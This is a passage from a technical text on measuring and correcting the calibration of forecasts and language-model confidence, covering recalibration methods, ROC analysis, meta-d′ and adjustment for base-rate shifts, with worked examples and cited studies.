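| Regression bias, reports too close together | Slope above 1 | Stretch reports away from the base rate |
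| Both biases | Average gap and slope other than 1 | Fit a line, or Platt scaling |
| Curved miscalibration | Frequencies bend away from the fitted line | Isotonic regression |

Shifting or stretching a probability can push it below 0 or above 1. Platt scaling avoids this by fitting the log-odds line from the previous section and converting the result back into a probability. Isotonic regression, described earlier as a way to choose bins, can fit any curve that never falls, but with few cases it will also fit chance variation. Someone with only a few hundred outcomes is usually better off estimating just one or two numbers, such as the line's slope and intercept.

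Temperature scaling estimates only one parameter, the temperature, and divides the log odds by it. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, used it alongside isotonic regression for models that classify violent events in Nigeria and Cameroon. A temperature above 1 pulls a yes-or-no probability toward 0.5, whatever the base rate. If harm occurs in 1% of cases and a monitor's reported probabilities are too spread out but correct on average, a temperature above 1 will raise most of them and create unconditional bias.

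Temperature scaling also cannot distinguish the high forecaster from the wide one. The best temperature for both is 1.8, which turns 0.8 into 0.68, 0.6 into 0.56 and 0.4 into 0.44, and lowers the reliability term from 0.01 to 0.0017. Better calibration at a temperature above 1 is therefore not evidence of regression bias, because the high forecaster has none, and a shift would remove its error completely.

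Platt scaling can greatly improve the probabilities that language models report. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted it separately for each model and subject area. The Brier scores of four models without special training fell by 0.077 to 0.102, while their AUROC changed by at most 0.003. The three trained models improved by only 0.001 to 0.007, but the best of them still led afterwards, with a Brier score of 0.171 against 0.200 for Claude Opus 5. Most of the untrained models' disadvantage therefore came from the probabilities they reported rather than how they ranked the cases. The improvement alone does not show how much of the error was a shift and how much was a wrong slope, which is a reason to publish both coefficients along with the scores.

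Rescaling helps less when the reports have little potential skill. In *Change My View?* (2026), language models predicted whether someone in an online debate would award a "delta", a mark for an argument that changed their mind. Rescaling Llama 3.1 70B's forecasts using a small amount of data improved their Brier score from 0.312 to 0.238 and their skill score from −0.350 to −0.030. This removed a large bias, but the rescaled forecasts were still slightly worse than the reference forecast.

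A correction can do more if it uses information besides the reported probability. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) describes a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast and produces a revised forecast. Two questions with the same initial forecast can then get different revised forecasts, so the limit on relabeling does not apply. Such a system is a second forecaster, and its results should be compared with those of a simple line fitted to the same outcomes.

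## Measuring how reports differ between right and wrong cases

Recalibration changes the numbers a system reports, but it cannot make them better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The likelihood-base-rate factorization measures this separation directly by grouping cases by outcome. A tester can plot it as two histograms on one axis: the reports among correct answers, p(f|x=1), and the reports among wrong answers, p(f|x=0). If the histograms coincide, the reports carry no information about the outcome. These are the heights of the bars in the running example:

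| Report | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The likelihood ratio of a report is p(f|x=1) divided by p(f|x=0). The report is evidence that the answer is correct if the ratio is above 1, and evidence that it is wrong if the ratio is below 1. A report of 0.7 has a ratio of 0.71, even though it sounds mildly confident, so a user who knows only that the model gets 68% of questions right should lower that estimate on seeing a 0.7.

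### From likelihood ratios back to calibration

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment. In terms of odds,

odds of the event given report f = likelihood ratio of f × π/(1 − π)

The base rate of 0.68 corresponds to odds of 0.68/0.32, or 2.125. Multiplying the three ratios by 2.125 gives odds of 4, 1.5 and 1, or probabilities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50. These are the shares of correct cases in the rows of the original table, so the two histograms and the base rate are enough to rebuild the calibration curve.

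The same equation shows how strong the evidence behind a calibrated report must be. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9, which at this base rate requires a likelihood ratio of 9/2.125, or 4.2. The model's 0.9s have a ratio of only 1.88, so they are overconfident at this base rate. With the same ratio, a report of 0.9 would be calibrated for a model that answered 83% of its questions correctly.

If every ratio is 1, the event frequency equals the base rate at every report. A calibrated forecaster with no discrimination must therefore always report the base rate, as *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) notes.

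### The ROC curve

A threshold turns reports into decisions, such as trusting every answer with a report of at least 0.7. The hit rate is the share of correct answers at or above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers at or above it. The ROC curve plots one against the other for every threshold:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
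| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Straight lines join these points, starting from (0, 0). The slope of each line is the likelihood ratio of the report that the lower threshold adds. In order, the slopes are 1.88, 0.71 and 0.47. The area under the lines, called the AUROC, is 0.65. Weather forecasters commonly use this area to measure discrimination, according to *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023).

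A reader can recover both histograms from a ROC curve with its thresholds marked, but not from the area under the curve (AUROC) alone. Suppose two systems each answer 680 of the same 1,000 questions correctly and use only a high and a low report. System A gives the high report to 30% of its correct answers and to no wrong ones. System B gives the low report to 30% of its wrong answers and to no correct ones. Both have an AUROC of 0.65. With system A, a user can act on 204 answers without error, but the other 796 are right only 60% of the time. With system B, a user can discard 96 answers that are all wrong, and the remaining 904 are right 75% of the time.

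The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is also a quick check on calibration. *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?* (Kubo, 2019) proves that for a calibrated forecaster the gap is largest when the threshold equals the base rate. This is because calibrated reports have likelihood ratios above 1 when they are above the base rate and below 1 when they are below it. In the running example, a threshold of 0.68 includes the 0.7 reports and gives a gap of 0.17. A higher threshold that excludes them gives a gap of 0.28, so the reports cannot be calibrated.

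Kubo compared this result with published data on ten models that forecast solar flares. The best threshold was within 0.05 of the base rate for the six models with good calibration, and 0.15 to 0.39 away for the four with poor calibration. However, a best threshold near the base rate does not prove good calibration. Kubo constructed a forecaster whose best threshold was exactly the base rate, even though its 50% forecasts came true only 26% of the time.

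### Sensitivity, criterion and meta-d′

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, treats a choice between two answers as a threshold on noisy evidence. Suppose a model must say whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory assumes that positive and negative sentences each produce a normal distribution of evidence on one scale, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two means is the sensitivity, d′. The model answers "positive" when the evidence exceeds its criterion, c. Both follow from how often it says "positive" to positive sentences (hits) and to negative ones (false alarms):

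d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. A model with rates of 93% and 31% also has a d′ of 2, so it discriminates equally well, but its c of −0.5 means it reports "positive" more readily.

Confidence involves a second judgment, about whether the answer just given is correct. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain why performance on the first judgment, the answer itself, limits performance on the second. If someone is guessing, their correct answers are correct only by chance, and nothing in the evidence distinguishes them from the errors. As d′ (sensitivity in the first judgment) rises, a larger share of errors comes from weak evidence near the decision criterion,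 where an observer can recognize them.

The theory gives the highest AUROC that confidence can reach for an unbiased observer whose confidence uses the same evidence as the answer:

| d′ | Accuracy | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

If the questions in the running example had been two-way choices of equal difficulty, 68% accuracy would have limited the AUROC to about 0.65. The model's unimpressive score would then be the best possible. Questions of mixed difficulty would raise the limit, because an observer can be confident on the easy ones.

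Meta-d′ corrects for this limit. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The tester computes d′ and c from the answers, then searches for the meta-d′ and confidence thresholds that best reproduce how often each rating occurs among correct and wrong answers. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio. According to Fleming and Lau, an M-ratio of 0.7 means 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the observer judges confidence.

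Fleming and Lau warn against skipping the fitting and applying the d′ formula directly to high and low confidence among right and wrong answers. If the evidence for the two kinds of sentence is normal with equal spread, the evidence for right and wrong answers is not normal and has unequal spread, so the result changes with the observer's overall level of confidence.

### Three models on two-way choices

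*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied meta-d′ to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences for sentiment and 10,000 for each of the other two tasks.

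| Model | Task | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | Speech or writing | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | Deleted "the" | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek | Sentiment | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Speech or writing | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Deleted "the" | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | Sentiment | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
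| | Speech or writing | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| | Deleted "the" | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

GPT-5's M-ratios for sentiment and for speech or writing are almost the same, so it used a similar share of the available evidence in both tasks. Its AUROC is much lower for speech or writing because it had less evidence in that task. The two measures can also rank results differently. DeepSeek on sentiment has a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing, but a lower M-ratio. Across the nine rows, AUROC and d′ have a rank correlation of 0.9.

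The AUROCs are low partly because the tasks are difficult and partly because the confidence ratings are coarse. The models used the whole five-point scale only for sentiment, and ties pull AUROC toward 0.5. Mistral had a meta-d′ of 0.86 on the deletion task but an AUROC of 0.55, while an ideal observer with a d′ of 0.86 and finely graded confidence would have an AUROC of about 0.64. The M-ratio largely corrects for coarse ratings, which makes it useful for studying how a model uses evidence. But someone deciding which of Mistral's answers to check has only the coarse ratings, so the AUROC of 0.55 is more relevant to them.

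AUROC also doesn't measure the criterion. In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that giving one answer carried a high risk. On the speech task, GPT-5's criterion was −0.13 without a warning, −1.21 with a warning about one answer and 1.00 with a warning about the other. If d′ stayed at 2.3, GPT-5 would mislabel 52% of the items of one kind with the first warning and 2% with the second. DeepSeek's criterion for sentiment moved much less, from 0.14 to 0.31. The wording of a prompt can therefore greatly change how often a model gives an answer, even if its discrimination stays roughly the same.

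### Open-ended questions

Meta-d′ requires a choice between two answers, and most questions that people put to language models are open-ended. Cacioli (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that if a researcher treats "correct" and "wrong" as the two kinds of item anyway, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 however good the confidence is. Dai and Wang's efficiency scores for confidence scales are also based on meta-d′, and their questions included open-ended mathematics problems. This is another reason to doubt the advantage of the 0–20 scale.

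Cacioli instead measured the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

information share = mutual information of correctness and confidence / entropy of correctness

It is 0 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when it fully reveals whether an answer is right. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. Confidence was the average log probability of the tokens in the answer. These are the results for the 5,000 trivia questions at a temperature of 1:

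| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Information share | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 1.01 |

Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy by 26 percentage points for the base Llama model, 24 for the instruct version and 17 for Gemma. Information share ranked the four models in the order of these gains, but AUROC gave the same ranking, so the new measure added nothing to it. Less accurate models also have more room to improve. The instruct model achieved 59% of its largest possible gain, compared with 55% for the base model and 47% for Gemma.

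The slope in the last column adds information that AUROC doesn't capture. It comes from plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate), this time with correct and wrong answers as the two groups. If confidence is normally distributed in both groups, the points lie on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation among wrong answers divided by the standard deviation among correct ones. Very high confidence is especially strong evidence that an answer is right when the slope is below 1, and very low confidence is especially strong evidence that it is wrong when the slope is above 1.

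The two Llama models have similar AUROCs. But based on their fitted lines, a confidence threshold that keeps 95% of correct answers would filter out about 49% of the base model's wrong answers and only 35% of the instruct model's.

These slopes depend heavily on the estimation method. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier analysis of three of the same models, estimated the ratio of standard deviations both from the slope and by fitting two normal distributions. The two estimates should agree if the distributions are normal, but for the base Llama model they were 0.78 and 1.17, so it is unclear whether its confidence varies more among right answers or wrong ones. Changing the bins moved Mistral's estimated sensitivity by 0.45 on average, while AUROC remained stable. Cacioli's later paper supports the normal model with straight-line fits that explain at least 98% of the variance,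 but this is weak evidence because hit rates and false-alarm rates always rise together.

Grading errors also affected the results. The first two versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Cacioli then found that the automatic scorer had marked 53% of one model's correct answers wrong, and 26% of another's, because it often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence. With better grading, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points and its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79. The relationship weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on the other 3,000 questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

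M-ratios become unstable when d′ is small. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions at two levels of numerical precision. The M-ratio for arts questions was 0.61 at the lower precision and 1.54 at the higher one, and the two rankings of four subject areas by M-ratio were unrelated. AUROC ranked the areas identically at both precisions. Cacioli attributes the reordering to a real effect of precision on d′, but noise could easily explain it. Every d′ was below 0.9, and in a related comparison the 95% interval for a change in meta-d′ ran from −0.46 to 0.42. The questions were also open-ended, so the M-ratio would have had no clear meaning even without noise.

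AUROC and the two histograms are therefore safer than the parameters of a fitted model for most tests of AI confidence. Meta-d′ is worth computing when the task is a real two-way choice, d′ is well above zero, and the aim is to compare tasks of different difficulty.

### The forecaster's dilemma

If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. Lerch and colleagues, whose extremist illustrated this problem, call it the "forecaster's dilemma". Such judgments have had serious consequences for forecasters. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

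The Brier score has the same problem if a tester computes it only for the 680 correct answers in the running example. Replacing the model's reports with the calibrated values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 improves the score over all 1,000 answers from 0.210 to 0.202, but worsens the score over the correct answers from 0.066 to 0.103. Reporting 1 for every answer would give a perfect score of 0 over the correct answers.

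Giving events extra weight has a similar but smaller effect. If squared errors count w times as much when the event happens, a forecaster who believes its probability is p gets the best expected score by reporting

wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a weight of 10, someone who believes the probability is 0.1 should report 0.53. Lerch and colleagues describe more generally how multiplying a score by a weight that depends on the outcome encourages forecasters to report something other than what they believe.

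A detection rate is the hit rate at one threshold, so reporting it alone has the same weakness. With a threshold of 0.7, the running example "detects" 85% of correct answers, but 69% of wrong answers also pass. The likelihood ratio of passing is therefore 0.85/0.69, or 1.24. Learning that an answer passed raises the probability that it is correct from 68% to only 72.5%. When harm is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is low.

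### Can p(f|x) be interpreted?

Lerch and colleagues conclude that verifiers should avoid grouping cases by outcome, because p(f|x) is much harder to interpret than p(x|f). Even the best possible forecasts look biased when grouped this way. In their simulation, the ideal forecasts average only 1 when the observed value is 3.

A decomposition of the Brier score that groups cases by outcome has the same difficulty. One term of the decomposition in *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* is the average squared distance between the outcome and the mean report for that outcome. In the running example, this term is 0.1873, and perfect recalibration raises it to 0.1875, so treating a high value as a fault would be a mistake.

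The objection applies less strongly to comparing the two groups. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (Ben Bouallègue, 2023) points out that ROC analysis already conditions on the outcome, so a tester can restrict it to certain outcomes and still interpret the result. The same restriction would invalidate a score such as the Brier score. The paper tests four indices used to warn of extreme rain, with data for Europe in the summer of 2021. Their ROC curves were similar over all cases, but when the test included only the wetter cases, two of the indices were better than the others at identifying extreme rain three and six days ahead.

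The choice of cases without the event matters just as much. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli compared the probabilities that models assigned to reference answers and to wrong ones. The separation was equivalent to an AUROC of roughly 0.89 to 0.99, assuming normal distributions, when the wrong answers were chosen at random, but close to 0.5 in most conditions when the models had produced them. The scorer probably marked some right answers as wrong, but a model is also likely to assign higher probabilities to its own mistakes than to random wrong answers. Similarly, a monitor that easily separates attacks from small talk may fail to separate them from legitimate security work, so the harmless cases in a test should resemble those that occur in use.

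## Predicting calibration when the base rate changes

A language model that gets 68% of its test questions right may get only 30% right when users ask harder ones. The likelihood-base-rate factorization lets a tester predict how calibration will change if the two distributions of reports, p(f|x=1) and p(f|x=0), stay the same. This assumption often fails for a model's confidence in its own answers.

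### The likelihood condition

A calibrated report f implies odds of f/(1 − f). These must equal the odds from Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio times π/(1 − π), so a report is calibrated exactly when

p(f|x=1) / p(f|x=0) = f/(1 − f) × (1 − π)/π

Kubo derives the same condition as a step toward the result about thresholds. The left side contains only the likelihoods, and the right side contains the base rate. If the likelihoods stay fixed, the equation can hold at only one base rate. So any report strictly between 0 and 1 that is calibrated at one base rate is miscalibrated at any other. Reports of exactly 0 and 1 are exceptions. For example, a calibrated report of 1 is never given for a non-event, so it stays calibrated however common non-events become.

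One of Kubo's simulated forecasters is calibrated for an event that happens 10% of the time, so its reports of 0.5 must have a likelihood ratio of 9. If the event became three times as common and the likelihoods stayed the same, the odds after a report of 0.5 would be 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9, and the event would happen after 79% of those reports.

In the running example, the reports of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would be calibrated at accuracies of 83%, 77% and 68% respectively, so they could not all be calibrated at the same accuracy.

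### The running example at 30% accuracy

Suppose the same model now gets 30% of its questions right, while the reports among right answers and among wrong answers keep their old distributions. Bayes' rule gives the new table:

| Report | Use at 68% accuracy | Share correct | Use at 30% accuracy | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 0.80 | 40% | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.60 | 34% | 0.23 |
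| 0.5 | 20% | 0.50 | 26% | 0.17 |

Answers with a report of 0.9 are now right 45% of the time, and answers with a report of 0.5, which was perfectly calibrated before, are right 17% of the time. ECE rises from 0.08 to 0.43, because the average report falls only from 0.76 to 0.73 while accuracy falls by 38 percentage points. The Brier score rises from 0.210 to 0.380, and the skill score falls from 0.035 to −0.81. AUROC stays at 0.65 because it depends only on the distributions of reports for right and wrong answers.

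By construction, the model's confidence in right answers and in wrong ones has not changed, but a tester who saw only the two ECEs might conclude that the model had become much worse at judging its own answers.

### Correcting the reports for a new base rate

If the new base rate is known and the likelihoods are fixed, the correction takes four steps:

1. Recalibrate the reports with outcomes from the old setting. In the running example, 0.9 becomes 0.8, 0.7 becomes 0.6, and 0.5 stays the same.
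2. Convert these probabilities to odds, here 4, 1.5 and 1.
3. Multiply by the ratio of new to old prior odds, (0.30/0.70) / (0.68/0.32), which is 0.202.
4. Convert back to probabilities, which gives 0.45, 0.23 and 0.17.

These are the frequencies in the table. The correction lowers the Brier score from 0.380 to 0.195 and leaves the order of the reports unchanged. It subtracts 1.6 from the log-odds of every recalibrated report.

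Skipping the first step leaves large errors. Applied to the raw reports, the other three steps turn 0.9 into 0.64, but those answers are right 45% of the time. The gap between the forecast and the observed frequency for these answers was 0.10 in the old setting and is now 0.20. The odds are wrong by the same factor in both settings, but that factor changes a probability more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1.

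### Estimating an unknown base rate

Often nobody knows the new base rate. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, show how to estimate it from the reports, without any new outcomes. Their method uses the EM algorithm, a standard way to fit a model when some of the data are missing. It starts with the old base rate as its estimate, corrects every report for that estimate, and takes the average of the corrected reports as the next estimate. It repeats the correction and averaging until the estimate no longer changes.

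An older method estimates the new accuracy using only a threshold on the reported probabilities. In the running example, 58.8% of right answers and 31.25% of wrong ones have a reported probability of 0.9. If 39.5% of new answers have that reported probability, the new accuracy must be (0.395 − 0.3125) / (0.588 − 0.3125), or 0.30.

Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data where the true base rate was 20%. Across 16 combinations of training and test sizes, EM overestimated the base rate by 3.3 percentage points on average, and the threshold method by 6.6. They then trained neural networks on balanced samples from three medical data sets and tested them on samples in which 20% of patients belonged to the rarer class:

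| Data set | Base rate estimated by EM | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

They also propose a likelihood-ratio test for whether the base rate has changed, because an unnecessary correction can slightly lower accuracy. On artificial data, the test was significant in all ten runs at each of eight changed base rates, and in none of the ten runs with an unchanged base rate.

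These results are encouraging, but the researchers changed the base rates by selecting cases according to their class, which guarantees that the likelihoods stay fixed. The classifiers also separated the classes well. Five rounds of EM were enough on the main artificial data set, whereas the running example would need nearly fifty to come within 0.01 of the correct value. The estimate in the running example would also be imprecise, because the reports carry so little information. With 1,000 ungraded answers, the standard error of the estimated accuracy would be about 0.055, even if the likelihoods were known exactly. Grading about 70 randomly chosen answers would give the same precision without assuming fixed likelihoods.

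The method also requires reports that were already calibrated before the shift. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested it on Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over options supplied by the caller. They resampled labeled test sets to change the class frequencies, so the likelihoods were again fixed. Jev has no known training base rate for a new task, so they used its average prediction on a development set. Even without a shift, Jev's ECE was 0.095 on financial sentiment and 0.279 on hate speech. With the shift, EM lowered its ECE by 0.027 and 0.018, respectively, and had no significant effect on the other three data sets. Recalibration with labeled examples lowered the error much further.

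Iqbal and colleagues explain that matching the average prediction does not make the individual probabilities correct, so EM may not converge to the true base rate for a miscalibrated model. They cite later work that found EM hard to outperform once the classifier had been calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), which proposes a newer estimator, also notes that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first.

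### When only the mix of questions changes

Fixed likelihoods are plausible when the outcome comes first and produces the evidence. For example, a disease causes symptoms, and during an epidemic more people have the disease but their symptoms are much the same. Likewise, if attackers send a monitor the same kinds of attack more often, the distribution of scores for attacks may not change, and neither may the distribution for harmless messages.

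For a model's correctness, the order is reversed, since the question comes first and whether the answer is right depends on it. An alternative assumption is therefore that the chance of success on each kind of question stays fixed and only the mix of questions changes.

Suppose that the three reports in the running example mark three kinds of question, which the model answers correctly 80%, 60% and 50% of the time. If users ask more of the hardest kind, the model will report 0.5 more often, but each report will be right as often as before. Accuracy could never fall to 30%, because even the hardest kind has a success rate of 50%. It could fall to 55% if the model reported 0.9 for 10% of its answers, 0.7 for 20% and 0.5 for 70%. The two assumptions then give very different results at the same accuracy:

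| | Original | Fixed likelihoods | Changed mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Share correct at 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Share correct at 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Share correct at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

With fixed likelihoods, calibration gets worse and discrimination stays the same. With a changed mix, ECE improves but AUROC falls. ECE improves because the model gives its one calibrated report more often. Applying the prior-odds correction to the changed mix would turn correct probabilities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 into 0.70, 0.46 and 0.37.

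EM would do even worse. It would count the many reports of 0.5 as evidence of wrong answers and estimate an accuracy of zero, although 55% of the answers are right. The reports are enough to detect the problem. If the likelihoods were fixed, the share of answers with a report of 0.9 would lie between 31%, the share among wrong answers, and 59%, the share among right ones. The actual share is 10%, so the likelihoods must have changed. A share inside that range would not confirm that they had stayed fixed.

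When a model forecasts whether its own answers are correct, the right assumption depends on what changed. A changed mix is plausible when the same kinds of question arrive in new proportions and the model's confidence reflects the kind. Fixed likelihoods are plausible when someone selects cases by outcome, for example by building a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Neither assumption is likely to hold when the new questions are harder in a way the model does not detect. Answers to which it assigns 0.9 will then be right less often, and its wrong answers may get higher probabilities than before.

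Medical researchers call a related problem the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* simulates a fall in prevalence by shifting the average of an underlying measurement while keeping its threshold constant. Sensitivity falls and specificity rises, each by about 30%, and the likelihood ratios change tenfold. A test developed on patients whom doctors already suspect of having a disease therefore performs differently when used to screen the public.

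### Checking the assumption with labeled data

A tester with graded cases from both settings can compare the two joint distributions by column to see whether the distribution of reports has changed among right answers or among wrong ones. Comparing them by row shows whether answers with a given reported probability are still right as often as before.

| What stayed the same | What changed | Response |
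|---|---|---|
| Columns | Base rate | Recalibrate, then multiply the odds |
| Rows | Mix of reports | Keep the old recalibration |
| Neither | Both | Recalibrate with new outcomes |

In the running example, 300 graded answers from the new setting would be plenty to check the rows. If accuracy had fallen to 30% with fixed likelihoods, about 119 of them would have a report of 0.9, and 45% of those would be right instead of 80%, a difference of about seven standard errors. The columns are harder to check. Only 90 of the 300 answers would be right, so the share of those with a report of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.055, and a change from 0.59 to 0.50 could easily go unnoticed.

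*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides formal tests for both directions. Its DetectShift method uses the same type of statistic to measure changes in the joint distribution, each marginal and each conditional, so a tester can compare the sizes of these changes.

With several hundred new outcomes, refitting the recalibration curve may be simpler than testing the assumptions behind the prior-odds correction. The correction is more useful with only a few dozen outcomes, which are enough to estimate the new base rate but not a whole curve.

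*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) shows that when the assumption fails, probabilities can be poorly calibrated even if the correction uses the true base rate. The paper applies the correction to a system that weighs a language model's memory against supplied text that may contradict it. On both test sets, GRACE and ClashEval, the calibration error was lowest with the true base rate. But on ClashEval, where the likelihoods had changed, even that lowest error was high.

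### Comparing models at the same accuracy

Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons between models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, examine two models with identical distributions of confidence among right answers and among wrong ones. Their Brier scores then depend on accuracy along a straight line. In the running example, the average squared error is 0.066 for right answers and 0.515 for wrong ones, so each ten points of accuracy lower the Brier score by 0.045. ECE also follows a straight line as long as no report is underconfident:

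ECE = f₀ − π(1 − f₁ + f₀)

where f₁ and f₀ are the average reports for right and wrong answers. With the running example's averages of 0.788 and 0.700, each ten points of accuracy lower ECE by 0.091. A more accurate model can therefore have a better ECE without being any better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues compared eight pairs of open models on five sets of questions. Three pairs differed in size and five in whether the model reasoned at length. They measured confidence by asking the model for a number, by taking the probability it gave to "true", and by checking agreement among ten samples. Across the 40 combinations of pair and question set, the gap in accuracy correlated with the gap in ECE at −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45).

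Their accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE) then compares each pair in three ways:

- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly. The median comparison kept 78% of the questions.
- Distribution alignment keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. To bring a model from 80% to 60%, each right answer counts 0.75 times and each wrong one twice.
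- Candidate alignment puts both models' answers into one pool, and each model states how likely every answer in the pool is to be correct.

The method can change the ranking, as it did for two Qwen2.5 models that stated their confidence on trivia questions:

| ECE | 7 billion parameters (41% correct) | 72 billion parameters (72% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Instance alignment | 0.270 | 0.276 |
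| Distribution alignment | 0.328 | 0.400 |
| Candidate alignment | 0.284 | 0.186 |

The larger model is better calibrated before adjustment and with candidate alignment. It is slightly worse calibrated with instance alignment and clearly worse with distribution alignment.

Rankings reversed in 0% to 53% of the comparisons by size, depending on the confidence method, metric and alignment. In the comparisons by reasoning mode, the highest reversal rate was 65%, for candidate alignment with agreement among samples. Reversals were noticeably more common when the accuracy gap exceeded ten points, but their frequency did not rise steadily beyond that.

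The highest rates come from few comparisons; the 53% is 8 out of 15. Over all 720 comparisons there were 265 reversals, and 122 of them (17% of all comparisons) persisted in at least 95% of bootstrap samples. That is still enough to make a ranking by unadjusted ECE unreliable evidence of which model judges its own answers better.

A matched accuracy may not be the right one to use. The larger Qwen model answers 72% of these trivia questions correctly, so the relevant ECE for someone deploying it on them is 0.206. The value of 0.400 describes a hypothetical version that is right only 41% of the time but has the same distributions of confidence for right and wrong answers. Users would encounter that version only if the questions changed, and then those distributions would probably change too.

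The likelihood condition strengthens the objection. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8, and another is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6. Both are perfectly calibrated. Distribution alignment reweights the first to 60% accuracy, which raises its ECE to 0.20 and ranks it below the second. Reweighting the second to 80% accuracy instead would reverse the ranking. Distribution alignment can therefore penalize a model for being calibrated at its real accuracy, and the ranking can depend on which accuracy the tester chooses.

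The objection is right when the goal is to choose a system to deploy, because what matters then is calibration at the accuracy expected in use. ACE is more useful for testing a claim such as "larger models know better when they are wrong", because an unadjusted ECE cannot separate that ability from accuracy. Even then, the two histograms of reports are more informative than a single matched score, since they show whether the larger model gives its wrong answers higher confidence. Yang and colleagues present ACE as a diagnostic and leave open how its rankings relate to decisions such as when a model should decline to answer.

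### African languages and equal difficulty

Matching accuracy by reweighting right and wrong answers gives a different result from matching it with harder questions. Grimbly (2026) tried both in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*. Seven open models answered 500 multiple-choice questions in English and the same questions translated into 16 African languages. Accuracy was about half as high in the African languages as in English. When confidence was measured by token probabilities, AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

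Grimbly first discarded correct English answers at random until the accuracies matched. This keeps the likelihoods fixed, and the AUROC gap stayed at about 0.22, as the theory predicts. The other comparisons used the difficulty of each English question, measured here by how often the other models in the study got it wrong:

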